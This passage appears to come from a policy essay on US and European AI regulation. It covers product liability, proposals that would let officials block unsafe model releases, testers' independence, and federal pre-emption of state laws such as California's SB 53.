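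*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would prefer to hold companies responsible for harm through product liability. Europe's strict new product liability rules apply from December 9, 2026. Liability gives every company a reason to be careful without making start-ups wait for approval. It works poorly for the worst disasters, because a court can't make a company pay more than it owns or compensate people who have been killed.

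He also fears that officials would use approvals to censor models. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that he predicted regulators would hold back releases until companies dealt with "disinformation". Amodei's June proposal tried to prevent this by limiting the blocking power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and calling for protection against political favouritism. That limit would do little to protect a company that could not appeal quickly to a court.

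Safety researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make the opposite complaint. They argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Exempting start-ups would not fix this. A legislature would need testers who don't depend on the companies for money, and a rule that an inconclusive test counts against release.

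### Federal and state law

Congress could still undo much of what campaigners have won in the states. In 2025, the Senate dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Amodei called the moratorium "too blunt" and warned that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

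Existing state AI laws mostly don't conflict, though supporters of federal pre-emption worry that companies will have to follow dozens that do. A developer can satisfy both California's usual 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour one by reporting within 72 hours. Complying becomes harder if states define incidents differently or demand incompatible tests, and each extra law adds paperwork.

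Amodei now wants a federal law to be "primarily" a minimum that states can exceed, although Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state safety rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts that Anthropic will lobby for what the essay describes. He suggested that others write a strong bill based on the essay and then ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the text, a demand that anyone could check.

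*Beyond our control*, in The Business Times, reports that the prospects for a federal law improved when Democrats won the midterm elections. Republican and Democratic senators had already been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court. If such a bill also overrode state law, campaigners would need to compare its duties with SB 53's line by line. A federal power to block releases would be very valuable if officials used it. But if the bill dropped the duty to follow a published framework, a watchdog would lose its legal basis for allegations like those against OpenAI.
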